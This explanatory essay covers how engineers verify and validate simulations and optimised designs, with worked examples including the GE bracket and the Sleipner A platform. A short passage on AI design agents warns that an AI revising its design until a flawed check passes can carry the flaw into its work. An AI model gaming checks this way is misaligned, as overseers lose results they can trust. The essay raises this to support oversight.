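# How engineering validates computed designs that no engineer fully understands, and what this offers the oversight of AI

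## How can a design be computed without anyone fully understanding it?

Engineering simulation uses computers to predict how an object will behave before anyone builds it, or in conditions too costly or dangerous to test. Engineers rely on it for aircraft, bridges, reactors and medical implants. A single simulation can take billions of arithmetic steps, and no engineer reads them. Some programs also propose the shape of a part instead of only calculating its strength, and AI systems can now design a part from a written brief. People still approve the results, based on checks the profession has developed over decades.

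A jet engine bracket shows how this works. In 2013 General Electric (GE) and GrabCAD, an online platform for engineers, invited the public to redesign the bracket, which sits on the outside of the engine and which crews use to move it. GE gives the weight of one such engine as 12,800 pounds. The original bracket weighed 2,033 grams, and entrants had to make it as light as they could while keeping four bolt holes and one attachment hole in set places. Under each of four loads, the stress had to stay below the yield stress of a titanium alloy, the point at which the metal bends permanently. *SimJEB* (Whalen, Beyene and Mueller, 2021) describes these rules and reports new simulations of 381 of the entries. *DeepJEB* (2024), a later dataset, lists the loads: 35.6 kilonewtons straight up (about the weight of 3.6 tonnes), 37.8 kilonewtons sideways, 42.3 kilonewtons on a diagonal, and a twist of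 565 newton-metres.

### From a piece of metal to a system of equations

If the bracket were a plain rod under tension, an engineer could calculate the stress by dividing the force by the rod's cross-sectional area. There is no such formula for a curved bracket with five holes. The equations of physics hold at every point in the metal, but there are infinitely many points.

Finite element analysis gets round this by cutting the object into small pieces, called elements, and assuming that each piece deforms in some very simple way. The full set of pieces is the mesh. Each piece then behaves rather like a spring. A spring obeys the rule that force equals stiffness times stretch; a four-cornered piece of titanium obeys the same rule with more numbers in it, because the force at each corner depends on how all four corners move. Neighbouring pieces share corners, and at every shared corner the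 forces have to balance. Writing out that balance for each corner, in each of three directions, gives one large system of equations:

K u = f

Here f lists the loads, u lists the unknown movements of the corners, and K collects the stiffnesses of all the pieces. The computer solves for u, then works out the stress in each piece from the way that piece has stretched.

Whalen and colleagues used pieces about 2 mm across, so the winning bracket, which weighed 327 grams, takes roughly 80,000 of them. For every corner of every piece, the program recorded the movement and the "von Mises stress", a single figure that combines pulling and shearing in all directions and that an engineer can compare with the yield stress. Each equation is simple enough for a school exercise. *Eighty Years of the Finite Element Method* (Liu, Li and Park, 2021) dates the method to 1941 and traces its spread to cars,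 aircraft, bridges and high-rise buildings, where the equations number in the millions.

Air and water need different bookkeeping, because they move through the region under study. To find out how air cools the bracket on a running engine, an engineer divides the space around the metal into cells. This is computational fluid dynamics, or CFD. In a gas, each cell holds five numbers: density, energy, and momentum in three directions. For mass, the rule over one short time step is

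new mass in the cell = old mass + inflow through the walls − outflow through the walls

Momentum and energy follow similar rules, with extra terms for pressure and friction. The program estimates conditions at each wall from the nearby cells, calculates the flows, updates every cell and begins the next time step.

Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating many-engine spacecraft*, modelled the exhaust of rockets with many engines on a grid of more than 100 trillion points. Each instant of the flow consists of over 500 trillion numbers, which a person reading one number a second would need about 16 million years to read.

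### A shape that nobody drew

In topology optimisation, the computer works out the shape of the part instead of only calculating how a person's design performs. The engineer specifies the space the bracket may fill, the holes, the loads and a limit on the amount of metal, and an optimiser searches for the arrangement of metal that deforms least under those loads. Several research groups have tried such programs on GE's bracket.

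The procedure is surprisingly short. Ferrari and Sigmund (2020), in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*, fit the version for flat shapes into 99 lines. Every element gets a density x between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid), and the program starts from an even grey. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Solve K u = f for the current densities.
2. For each element, calculate how much stiffer the whole part would become with slightly more metal there.
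3. Raise the density where the gain is large and lower it where the gain is small, keeping the total within the budget.
4. Go back to the first step, until the shape settles.

The program minimises the compliance, c = uᵀf, which is the sum of each load multiplied by the distance that its point of application moves. To remove grey areas of intermediate density, the program sets the stiffness of an element to roughly E₀x³, where E₀ is the stiffness of solid metal and x is the element's density. A half-dense element therefore uses half the metal but supplies only an eighth of the stiffness, so the densities drift towards 0 or 1. The remaining metal forms struts and webs where it contributes enough stiffness to justify its use.

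The design depends on what is being optimised and on how the calculation is done. Compliance measures stiffness, so a design that scores well may still buckle or crack after years of use, and someone has to check for those failures separately. The same problem can also have several locally best designs, so the optimiser may not find the best one overall. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) examines this difficulty. Optimisers also often produce checkerboards, in which solid and empty elements alternate and the solid ones touch only at their corners. Metal joined like that would have almost no strength, but the finite element calculation overstates its stiffness, so the optimiser favours the pattern. The usual remedy, as *Neural topology optimization* (2024) describes, is a filter that blends each element's density with those of its neighbours.

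At full scale the method needs a supercomputer. In *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis*, Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues (2020) applied it to the steel deck girder of a suspension bridge, using 2.1 billion elements and 400 rounds of redesign. Runs took up to 85 hours on 16,000 processor cores. Curved internal panels appeared where bridge designers have put flat cross-walls for some sixty years. The team could see that the panels carried the load directly to the hangers instead of in a zigzag. They drew a simplified version that a steelworks could plausibly make and tuned its plate thicknesses. They calculated that the resulting girder would be 28.4 per cent lighter, but left fatigue, buckling and wind vibration for later study.

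### What "nobody understands it" can mean

The complaint that nobody understands a computed design covers three different situations, and what helps with one of them may do nothing for another.

Sometimes nobody can follow the calculation, a problem the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he defines a process as opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and as essentially opaque if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A student can read a 99-line program in an afternoon and still have no hope of following the arithmetic it performs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) extends the term to deep neural networks, where training adds to the complexity.

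The definition leaves unclear which elements are relevant, as Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through*. If an element is a whole round of solving, there are few enough for an engineer to inspect each result, but if it is a single addition, it is doubtful that each one matters. The philosophers Durán and Formanek had proposed calling a simulation opaque when no one can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart objects that this only restates a problem that engineers already know and tackle by running the program on cases with known answers.

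A person might also follow every step and still be unable to explain why the shape works. Beisbart imagines a scientist who has checked each computation in a simulation but cannot tell why the outcome arose, or what a small change would have done to it. An engineer who understands the bracket's shape can say roughly, without running the program again, which strut has to get thicker if one bolt hole moves a centimetre inwards. An engineer could probably do this for the winning entry, by the Indonesian engineer M Arie Kurniawan. He took the idea from the H-beam, and any engineering student can explain why an H-beam puts its metal far from the middle. The shape of his bracket is not mysterious, even though its stress calculation is as opaque as any other. An optimised bracket may come without such an explanation, and whether it needs one is disputed.

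In other cases, no single person knows the whole system. A jet engine has specialists for its alloys, combustion and control software, and none of them could vouch for the others' work. Beisbart reports that the philosopher Cyrille Imbert makes a similar point about simulations, which often draw on several fields. Humphreys rightly distinguishes this division of knowledge from opacity. A group that divides a job can still cover all of it, but no group, however large, could reproduce the computations in most simulations. Good documentation and clear handovers help with divided knowledge, but they do not make a very long computation easier to follow.

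### Four words for four jobs

Engineers have standard terms for the different ways a computed result can mislead them. The definitions here follow *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching text from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

Verification means checking how close the computer's answer comes to the exact solution of the chosen equations. For the bracket, this includes checking whether the program contains a mistake and whether 2 mm pieces are small enough. Whalen and colleagues acknowledge that a few badly shaped pieces in their meshes hardly affect the computed movements, but that the stresses would be more accurate with better pieces and with rounded corners instead of sharp ones. The checkerboard is also a verification problem, because the error is in the numerical solution, not the physics. Oberkampf and Trucano (2000), in *Validation Methodology in Computational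 Fluid Dynamics*, call verification a matter of mathematics and validation mainly a matter of physics.

Validation compares the result with measurements. The simulated bracket is made of flawless, uniform titanium and held by perfectly rigid bolts, whereas the real one may be 3D-printed and bolted to a casing that flexes slightly. GE put the ten shortlisted brackets in a testing machine and reports pulling them with up to 9,500 pounds of force, which is the diagonal load of 42.3 kilonewtons. One bracket failed, although the contest rules had required every design to stay below the yield stress. Such a test shows whether a part holds. To validate the model as well, engineers must compare the measured movements and strains with the computed ones and decide whether they agree closely enough for the purpose. The NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation*, which NASA hosts,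 notes that an early concept may need only the general pattern of shock waves, while a detailed design needs an accurate pressure.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the result may be from all causes combined. Titanium varies from batch to batch, a printed wall may come out too thin, a crew may pull at an odd angle, and the mesh adds its own error. If the computed stress is 700 megapascals but the true value could be anywhere from 600 to 900, the part might yield, even though 700 is well below the yield stress of around 860.

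Calibration means adjusting numbers in the model until its results agree better with measurements, and people easily mistake it for validation. Suppose the calculated movement at the attachment hole under the vertical load is 0.8 mm, and the measured movement is 1.0 mm. An analyst can close the gap by lowering the elastic modulus of titanium (its resistance to stretching) in the program from 113.8 to 91 gigapascals, because in this model the movement is inversely proportional to the modulus. The resulting match is no evidence for the model, since the analyst picked the number to produce it. If the actual cause was a bolt that flexed, the model will probably be wrong again under the twisting load. The adjustment also leaves the computed stress, which determines whether the bracket yields, unchanged, because stress does not depend on the modulus in a part made of one material with rigid supports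 and given forces.

Calibration is still legitimate. Turbulence models contain constants that somebody had to fit, and Oberkampf and Trucano describe studies of underground waste stores in which the rock's properties are so poorly known that calibration has to come first. But the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* warns that fitting a code to one class of problems may make it less general. An adjusted model needs validation against measurements that were not used to adjust it.

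Software engineers use the words "verification" and "validation" differently, which can cause confusion. In definitions that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers adopted in 1984, both words mean checking a product against stated requirements, and the check need not involve measurements of the physical world. Computer scientists and the nuclear safety community adopted these definitions too. Oberkampf and Trucano correctly expected the confusion to last.

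Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, have since included GE's bracket in a pool of written design briefs for AI agents, from which they drew a test of 50. The bracket's brief allows it to weigh at most a kilogram and move at most a millimetre at the pin hole, and also limits stress and buckling. The agents wrote the designs, and a finite element program "validated" them, in the software engineer's sense of the word. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement of its brief. When one of the models could revise its work repeatedly in response to the failures, 9 of its 50 designs passed.

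The solver runs the same analysis on an AI's bracket as on Kurniawan's, which is encouraging. But an AI that revises its design until the numbers pass is working much as the optimiser did when it produced checkerboards, and a flaw in the check can end up in the design. AI systems now also write programs and scientific claims, and there is far less physics to check these against. Which of the engineers' checks still work when an AI is the author?

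## How do engineers know that the computer solved its equations correctly?

Before engineers compare a result with any measurement, they do verification, which has to catch both mistakes in the program and meshes that are too coarse. Patrick Roache, a specialist in computational fluid dynamics, sharply distinguishes code verification, which searches the program for mistakes, from solution verification, which estimates the error in one particular run.

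*Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) notes that engineers can mostly do code verification once for a given set of program options, while every substantially new simulation needs its own solution verification. Code verification must come first, because an error estimate means very little if the program implements its equations incorrectly.

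### Making up the answer in advance

The obvious way to test a program is to give it a problem with a known answer, but complicated equations have few such problems, and those tend to be too easy. Roy gives the example of a fluid between two flat plates, one of which slides. The fluid's speed rises in a straight line from one plate to the other. Friction enters the equations through the curvature of that line. A straight line has no curvature, so the friction term is zero everywhere, and a program with a badly wrong friction term could still pass.

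In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester picks an answer and then works out which problem it solves. Take a metal rod one metre long, with both ends at zero degrees and heat entering along its length. The temperature T obeys

−k d²T/dx² = s

where x is the position along the rod, k is the conductivity of the metal and s is the heat supplied at each point. The second derivative measures how sharply the temperature curve bends. The test then goes as follows:

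1. Choose an answer. T = sin(πx) will do, since it is zero at both ends and one degree in the middle.
2. Put the answer into the equation to find the heat supply that would produce it. With k = 1, differentiating the sine twice gives s = π² sin(πx). This is the source term.
3. Give the program the source term and the end temperatures, but not the answer, and run it on finer and finer meshes.
4. Compare each result with the sine curve, and check that the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts.

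A simple program estimates the bend at each point from the temperature there and at the two neighbouring points. Calculus shows that the error in this estimate is proportional to h², where h is the spacing between points, so halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter. The exponent, 2, is the program's formal order of accuracy. The table gives the error in the middle of the rod for a correct program and for one where a typing mistake makes k one per cent too large.

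| Pieces in the rod | Error, correct program | Error, faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.3% | +4.3% |
| 8 | +1.3% | +0.3% |
| 16 | +0.32% | −0.7% |
| 32 | +0.08% | −0.9% |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of about four each time, while the faulty program's error settles near −1 per cent, however fine the mesh. But with eight pieces, the faulty program gives the better answer, because the typing mistake and the mesh error nearly cancel. Anyone who tested only that mesh would have picked the wrong program. Roy therefore ranks an expert's impression of the output as the weakest test of a code, and a match between the observed and the formal order as the strongest.

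Roy also describes a test of two flow programs, Premo and Wind, on the equations for a gas without friction. The chosen answer was a pattern of sine and cosine waves in density, velocity and pressure. Such a flow would never occur in practice, but the test concerns only the mathematics. The source terms run to many lines, and Roy recommends deriving them with algebra software. Across five meshes, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, the errors in both programs shrank at roughly the expected second-order rate. However, the cells were rectangular, and Roy adds that a more general test would use stretched and skewed ones.

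The tester should choose an answer that makes every term in the equations active, with none so large that a mistake in a smaller term goes unnoticed. The program must also be able to handle the answer. A negative gas temperature, for example, would crash any code that takes the square root of the temperature.

According to Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They used blind tests to show which kinds of mistake it exposes and which it misses. It misses mistakes that only make the program slow or prone to crashing, since these leave the solution unchanged, and mistakes in options that were not switched on during the test. The method also relies on smooth solutions, and in 2004 Roy still described its use on shock waves, where pressure jumps abruptly, as an open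 research issue. The tester must also add source terms to the program, which the user of a closed commercial package may be unable to do. Otherwise the routine is mechanical enough for an AI agent to run on code it has just written.

### How wrong is this run?

An engineer can still use a good program incorrectly, and some of the checks for this take almost no effort. The NPARC Alliance advises users to confirm that a duct conserves mass, meaning as much air leaves as enters, and that total pressure never rises along an engine inlet. For the jet engine bracket, the forces at the four bolts must add up to the applied load. A run that fails any of these checks is wrong, but the checks don't catch every error. A run on a coarse mesh can conserve mass perfectly and still get the pressure distribution wrong.

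The computer also usually solves large systems of equations by repeated approximation, and someone has to decide when to stop it. Many analysts stop when successive answers barely differ, but Roy warns that this can also happen because progress has stalled. A much better test is to put the current answer back into the equations and measure how far they are from balancing. Rounding adds another error. A computer working to about seven digits may return 0.9999999 for three times a third. Roy wants the errors from stopping early and from rounding to be at least 100 times smaller than the mesh error before anyone measures how quickly the mesh error shrinks.

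The mesh error is harder to estimate, because in real work nobody knows the exact answer. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson found a way round this while calculating the stresses in a masonry dam by hand. Suppose that the error is roughly C hᵖ, where C is some constant and p is the order of accuracy. Run the same problem on three meshes, each with cells r times as wide as the one before, and call the results f₁ (finest), f₂ and f₃ (coarsest). If F is the exact solution of the equations, then

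f₁ ≈ F + C hᵖ
f₂ ≈ F + C (rh)ᵖ
f₃ ≈ F + C (r²h)ᵖ

Subtracting neighbouring lines removes F, and dividing one difference by the other removes C. What remains gives the observed order, and from that an estimate of the exact solution, which is Richardson extrapolation:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r
F ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1)

Suppose a program calculates the air drag on a part as 1.06 newtons on a coarse mesh, 1.02 on a mesh with cells half as wide, and 1.01 after another halving. The differences are 0.04 and 0.01, and their ratio is 4, so the order of convergence is p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. The extrapolated drag is 1.01 − 0.01/3, or about 1.0067 newtons.

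That figure is itself an estimate, and the exact solution may lie on either side of it. In 1994 Roache therefore proposed reporting a band around the finest result, the grid convergence index (GCI):

GCI = Fs × |(f₂ − f₁) / f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

Fs is a safety factor. With Fs = 1.25, the drag example gives 1.25 × 0.0099 / 3, or about 0.4 per cent. The engineer would report 1.01 newtons, plus or minus 0.4 per cent, a band that includes 1.0067. With Fs = 1, according to Roy, the band would contain the exact solution only about half the time. Roache recommends 1.25 when three meshes confirm the formal order, and 3 when the analyst has only two meshes and has to assume that order. Roy cites two studies in which 1.25 worked well, one of them using at least sixteen meshes for every case, but says specialists still dispute which factor would give 95 per cent confidence.

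Many people leave out the division by rᵖ − 1 and report only that their answer changed by 5 per cent between meshes. Roy shows that a 5 per cent change implies an error of about 0.7 per cent with a third-order program and cells half as wide, but can imply an error of 9 per cent with a first-order program and a refinement ratio of 1.5. An analyst can also make the change as small as desired by hardly refining the mesh.

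The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* works through a real case, the share of total pressure that remains after air passes through a supersonic inlet. Three successively finer meshes gave 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order is 1.79 against a formal order of 2, the extrapolated value is 0.9713 and the index is 0.10 per cent. To check whether the meshes were fine enough, the page divides the index for the coarser pair by rᵖ times the index for the finer pair. The result is 1.002, close to 1 as it should be.

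This last test is much weaker than it looks. When p comes from the same three results, the ratio always reduces to f₁/f₂, which here is 0.97050/0.96854, or 1.002. It will be close to 1 whenever the two finest results are close to each other, whether or not the theory holds. An observed order that agrees with the formal one is better evidence, as is a fourth mesh whose result matches the value predicted from the first three. In the drag example, the fourth mesh should give 1.0075.

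The procedure assumes that a single error term dominates. On coarse meshes several terms matter, and refining the mesh can at first make a result worse. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, includes a case where the error in a bending moment grew when the mesh went from two elements along each edge to four. Roy says no safety factor is sure to be large enough under such conditions. Shock waves also violate the assumption. The NPARC Alliance considers the extrapolation invalid close to a shock but usable for quantities computed from the whole flow, such as drag.

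The exact stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner is infinite, so the computed stress there has no finite value F to converge to. If successive meshes give 100, 137 and 188 megapascals at the corner, the formula gives an order of −0.46, which is negative because the gap between results is growing. Real corners are slightly rounded, and modelling the rounding makes the stress finite.

### The sinking of Sleipner A

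On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger. Its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering it to prepare for fitting the deck. The crew heard a loud bang, and water poured into one of the shafts faster than the pumps could remove it. All 22 people on board got off, and the base sank within 18 minutes. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000), by Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, whom the platform's structural designers hired to study the failure, puts the total loss at about $700 million.

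The base was a cluster of 24 concrete cells, four of which rose into shafts. The small triangular spaces between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top, so seawater filled them and pressed on their walls. The owner, Statoil, traced the leak to one of these walls. According to Oil & Gas Journal's summary of the investigation, *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements, and the computed shear forces in the area that failed were only 53 per cent of the correct values. The shear force here is the force from the water that pushes the wall off its supports, and it helps determine how much steel the wall needs. Later accounts put the shortfall at between 43 and 47 per cent.

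In *Resonating Cultures*, Wackers (2004) uses internal reports and interviews with the engineers to reconstruct how this happened. To save weight, the team had thinned the walls. The tricell walls were then too long for their thickness, so the team shortened them by filling in the sharp corners with concrete. This cut the number of elements in the wall from six to four. Some elements were also skewed, by 13 and 26 degrees, well within the 45-degree limit in the team's handbook. Veritec, an outside firm that reviewed the design, raised concerns about irregular elements. The team had consultants examine them and corrected some, but left those in the tricells unchanged.

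NAFEMS repeated the calculation with a similarly distorted mesh. The shear was about 48 per cent wrong at the point inside the element where the program evaluates stress, and 62 per cent wrong if one took that value as the shear at the end of the wall. With rectangular elements, the average shear at the same kind of point was exact. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), a student paper, adds that the analysts used a parabola to extend their results to the end of the wall, although the shear in such a wall varies linearly.

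A much simpler calculation gives the right force. Treat the wall as a beam between two supports, with water pressing evenly along it. By symmetry, each support carries half the load:

shear force at each end = pressure × span / 2

In NAFEMS's simplified model, the wall spans 5 metres. Under 65 metres of seawater, each end has to carry about 1.6 meganewtons for every metre of height, roughly the weight of 165 tonnes. A computed shear of only 53 per cent of that leaves almost half the water's push unaccounted for. Like adding up the forces at the bracket's bolts, this check needs no mesh. NAFEMS found that even a coarse model gives the exact shear if the engineer uses the forces at the element corners, which balance the load, instead of the stresses. Refining the mesh would have been a less direct remedy. When NAFEMS added up the stresses in the usual way, its results still had a spread of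 about 20 per cent on the finest mesh, because of the sharp corner at the end of the wall.

Nobody did the sum because the software's own errors kept engineers from checking the place that needed it. The software examined several thousand places under several hundred loads and selected the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. But it underestimated the force on the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so the ends of those walls were never selected, as Collins and colleagues explain.

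Wackers argues that the team made no error by the standards of the time. No rule banned skewed elements, similar ones had passed review on an earlier platform, and the design went through its formal quality checks. A professor in Trondheim told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen the mistake, but Wackers thinks this is true only in hindsight. Wackers explains convincingly why the mesh looked acceptable. But engineers could have caught a computed wall load that was half the true one without knowing that the mesh was flawed, and Statoil's investigators faulted the project for making few independent evaluations of the computer's results.

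The steel made matters worse. Stirrups, the thin bars that tie the two faces of a wall together, stopped just below the point of failure, and the T-headed bars across the corner were only about a metre long. Collins and colleagues calculated that extending the stirrups higher, or lengthening the T-headed bars by half a metre, would have let the wall withstand another 20 metres of water. The wall broke under about 65 metres of water, although it should have been safe at 70 and, with the required safety factor of 1.5, should have held until 105. SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil, blamed the combination of a serious error in the finite element analysis and poorly anchored steel. Norwegian Contractors had eight sections tested at full scale, and Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the tests confirmed the cause.

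Gas deliveries were due in 1993, so the engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era, and had built most of it before the new computer results arrived. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), a SINTEF paper, recommends more teaching of basic structural mechanics. It also recommends that commercial software automatically warn users when a model risks this kind of error.

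A perfect mesh would probably not have saved the Sleipner platform, though people often blame its loss on a bad one. Statoil's investigators concluded that the joint would have been wrong even with the correct forces, because it needed its own detailed analysis. The formula for the wall's strength, from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, was also wrong, because it overstated how much compression helps concrete resist shear. Collins and colleagues report that, by that formula, the wall would hold until the water reached 120 metres, more than the 105 required and almost twice the depth at which it broke.

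Refining the mesh cannot reveal a mistake like that. Neither can manufactured solutions, because the tester derives the source term from the same equation that the program solves. In the rod example, a tester who wrongly believed that k was 1.01 would have derived a source term to match, and the faulty program would have passed. Collins and colleagues came close to the real failure, with a prediction of 62 metres, by using a different theory of how reinforced concrete carries shear, which researchers at the University of Toronto had built on years of laboratory experiments.

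## How do they know that the equations describe the real object?

The theory that came close to predicting Sleipner A's failure was based on years of laboratory experiments. But many published experiments are of little use for validation, and a wrong model can match a measurement for several reasons.

### Experiments designed to test a program

A validation experiment measures how well a program predicts. Most experiments have other aims, of which Oberkampf and Trucano list three: to discover how a physical process works, to supply numbers for a model, or to find out whether a product is good enough, as GE did when it pulled on the ten brackets. Validation can call for different apparatus. Some wind tunnels have perforated walls, which make the air behave more as it would in open sky. Aircraft designers want that, but the flow through the holes is very hard to describe well enough to put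 into a program. Solid walls disturb the air more, but a program can reproduce the disturbance, so they suit validation better.

Modellers and experimenters should therefore plan the work together, and the experimenters should measure everything the program takes as input. For an aircraft model in a wind tunnel, that includes the condition of its surface and the shape of its wings as the air bends them. Journal articles rarely give this much detail. Without it, an analyst has to guess the missing inputs and can keep changing the guesses until the result matches the experiment.

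The main safeguard is to withhold the experiment's result from the analysts until they have handed in their predictions, with estimates of their own errors. They do receive a full description of the experiment as the experimenters actually carried it out. Oberkampf and Trucano have heard analysts ask why they should refine the mesh any further when the code already agrees with the data. Anyone who works like that will stop at whichever mesh happens to agree, perhaps because two errors have cancelled. Oberkampf and Trucano also advise keeping managers out of the first comparison, since people stop admitting weaknesses once one team can tell the boss how far off the other was.

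The experimenters must also state how far off their measurements may be, and people often underestimate this. W. J. Youden of the US National Bureau of Standards collected 15 measurements of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, made from 1895 to 1961. Each new value fell outside the range of error that the previous team had given. Repeating a measurement reveals random scatter, but not an error that shifts every reading by the same amount. Oberkampf and colleagues looked for such errors in three hypersonic wind tunnels by comparing runs that would have given identical results if the airflow had been perfectly even. Uneven flow accounted for up to 90 per cent of the total uncertainty.

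### Subtracting the measurement from the prediction

ASME's standard for validating flow and heat calculations, V&V 20, combines these uncertainties in one comparison. Call the simulated value S and the measured value D. The comparison error is

E = S − D

Nobody knows the true value, but it drops out of the subtraction. S differs from the truth because of errors in the model, the inputs and the numerical solution, and D differs from it because of measurement error. So

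E = model error + input error + numerical error − measurement error

Validation is after the model error alone. Engineers cannot know the other errors exactly, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be. Independent errors seldom all push in the same direction, so the standard adds their squares instead of the uncertainties themselves:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model error then probably lies within E ± u_val.

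Suppose a program predicts a pressure of 105 kilopascals where a gauge reads 100, with standard uncertainties of 1 from the mesh, 2 from the inputs and 2 from the gauge. Then E is 5 and u_val is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the model error is 5 ± 3 kilopascals, and the model probably overestimates the pressure. If the errors follow a bell curve, that range captures the true model error about two times in three. For roughly 95 per cent confidence, the engineer would double the uncertainty, giving 5 ± 6. That range includes zero, so the engineer could no longer rule out that the model has no error at this point.

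If the gauge is replaced with a poor one that has an uncertainty of 10, u_val rises to √(1 + 4 + 100), or about 10.2, and the difference of 5 fits well inside it. Someone who checks only whether the two values agree within their uncertainty will prefer this experiment, although the model is the same and the experiment reveals less about it. A coarse mesh or vague inputs have the same effect. Comparing the whole band with what the purpose requires avoids this problem. If the design can tolerate an error of 12 kilopascals, the good gauge shows that the model is adequate, because even the doubled band ends at 11. With the poor gauge, the error could easily be 15, so the engineer has not shown that the model is adequate.

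The result applies only to the quantity that the experimenters measured. Oberkampf and Trucano estimate that computing the heat flow into the surface of a simple wing takes 100 to 1,000 times as many grid points as computing the total force on it to the same accuracy. The computed total can be accurate even when the local pressures are wrong, because too much pressure in one place can offset too little in another. They therefore recommend measuring both totals and local details in the same experiment.

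### From a strip of material to a whole aircraft

Engineers can rarely do all this on a complete aircraft, so they validate in stages. Heinrich's *Verification & validation of CFD and fluid-structure-interaction simulation for digital certification* describes the pyramid that aircraft makers use for structures. The bottom level consists of coupons, which are small samples of material. In a composite, a coupon has layers that all run in one direction, while an element, the next level up, has layers that run in several. The higher levels are details, such as a particular joint, then subcomponents, and finally major components such as a wing.

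Engineers get their best measurements from the test objects that least resemble an aircraft. Coupons, which are small samples of material, give its stiffness and strength, and they are cheap enough for engineers to break many and see how much the results vary. But coupon tests don't show how a bolted joint fails. Engineers can learn that by testing a structural detail, such as a single joint, though not how a real wing shares its load among dozens of joints. A complete aircraft includes every interaction, but engineers have few to test and struggle to measure all the inputs. Oberkampf and Trucano consider a true validation experiment at that level extremely difficult, if not impossible, for complex systems.

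The pyramid also relies on the assumption that confidence in the parts adds up to confidence in the whole. This works less well when the parts strongly affect one another. Oberkampf and Trucano give the example of a hypersonic cruise missile, whose protective coating wears away in the heat. Gas from the coating alters the airflow, and vibration of the skin can alter where the flow becomes turbulent, which affects the heating. Separate experiments on the coating, the air and the skin would not capture that feedback loop. Each pyramid also covers only one class of conditions, so engineers who want to simulate a crash have to build another.

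Skipping a level can be just as serious: at Sleipner A, the full-scale tests of the wall came only after the platform had sunk.

Heinrich proposes a similar pyramid for airflow, and the early results show how careful engineers must be when they treat success on a simple case as evidence about a more complex one. For a simple wing section, the program predicted lift well at moderate angles but put the stall too late and greatly overestimated the drag. Heinrich blames the late stall partly on the mesh and partly on an input that made the simulated air far more turbulent than the real air. The case still counts as passed, because the program is meant for predicting the loads on a glider wing that stays well away from stall. That is reasonable as long as anyone who reports the result also states this restriction. Further up the pyramid, on a wing with slats and flaps, the same program gave too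 little lift at high angles, an error that engineers could not have corrected for by looking at the error on the simple section.

### Many teams, one wing

Aircraft engineers test their programs against one another in public. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has sponsored workshops on predicting drag since 2001 and on predicting high lift, which aircraft need for take-off and landing, since 2010. The organisers publish the shape of an aircraft and the flight conditions. Teams from companies, universities and government laboratories compute the forces with their own programs, and the organisers compare the results with one another and usually with wind-tunnel data.

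Participants in the first workshop submitted 35 solutions from 14 programs for a wing and fuselage in cruise. Hemsch (2002) analysed them in *Statistical Analysis of CFD Solutions from the Drag Prediction Workshop* and found that most of the drag values lay in a band 50 to 80 "counts" wide, with five clearly outside it. A count is 0.0001 of the drag coefficient, and the aircraft's entire drag was only about 300 counts. Hemsch treated the scatter as the noise of the whole profession, without taking any one solution as the right answer. That noise is roughly the uncertainty a customer faces without knowing which team will do the work. The scatter in the wind tunnels' drag measurements was also considerably larger than aircraft makers wanted.

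By the seventh workshop, in 2022, predictions for cruise were much better. Tinoco and Keye, in *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model*, shifted each team's curve of lift against wing angle so that they all passed through one measured point. The curves then almost coincided up to a lift coefficient of about 0.57. (The lift coefficient is the lift divided by the wing's area and the pressure of the oncoming air.) Shifting the curves removes any constant error, so the match shows that the programs agree about how lift changes with angle, not about its absolute value. Above 0.57 the shifted curves spread apart, because shock waves were making the air detach from the wing. At the steepest angle, the predicted lift coefficients differed by 0.05. A few solutions matched the measurements very well there, and Tinoco and Keye could not say why.

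The predictions still fail mainly when the flow separates, or detaches from the surface. This matters most during landing, when an aircraft flies slowly with its nose up, with slats extended from the front of the wing and flaps from the back. Tilting the wing further adds lift until the air can no longer follow the upper surface. Then the wing stalls and lift drops. The maximum lift before the stall determines how slowly the aircraft can safely fly.

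Most programs average the turbulence over time and represent the effect of the eddies with a turbulence model, an approach called RANS (Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes). *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews four rounds of workshops, during which participation grew from 21 groups to 44 but RANS remained unreliable near maximum lift. Coding mistakes may explain part of the variation between programs' results. In 2017, only 6 of 19 programs fully reproduced the reference results for the most popular turbulence model. In 2022, nearly all the programs did acceptably on a similar check, but the results from those that passed still differed widely for the full aircraft.

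Some RANS results did match the measured lift, though usually for the wrong reasons. Experimenters had coated the wind-tunnel model with oil, which the moving air draws into streaks that show where the flow has separated. Compared with these streaks, the computed flow separated too much towards the wing tip and too little near the fuselage. The two errors partly cancelled in the total lift, so comparing lift alone would not have revealed them.

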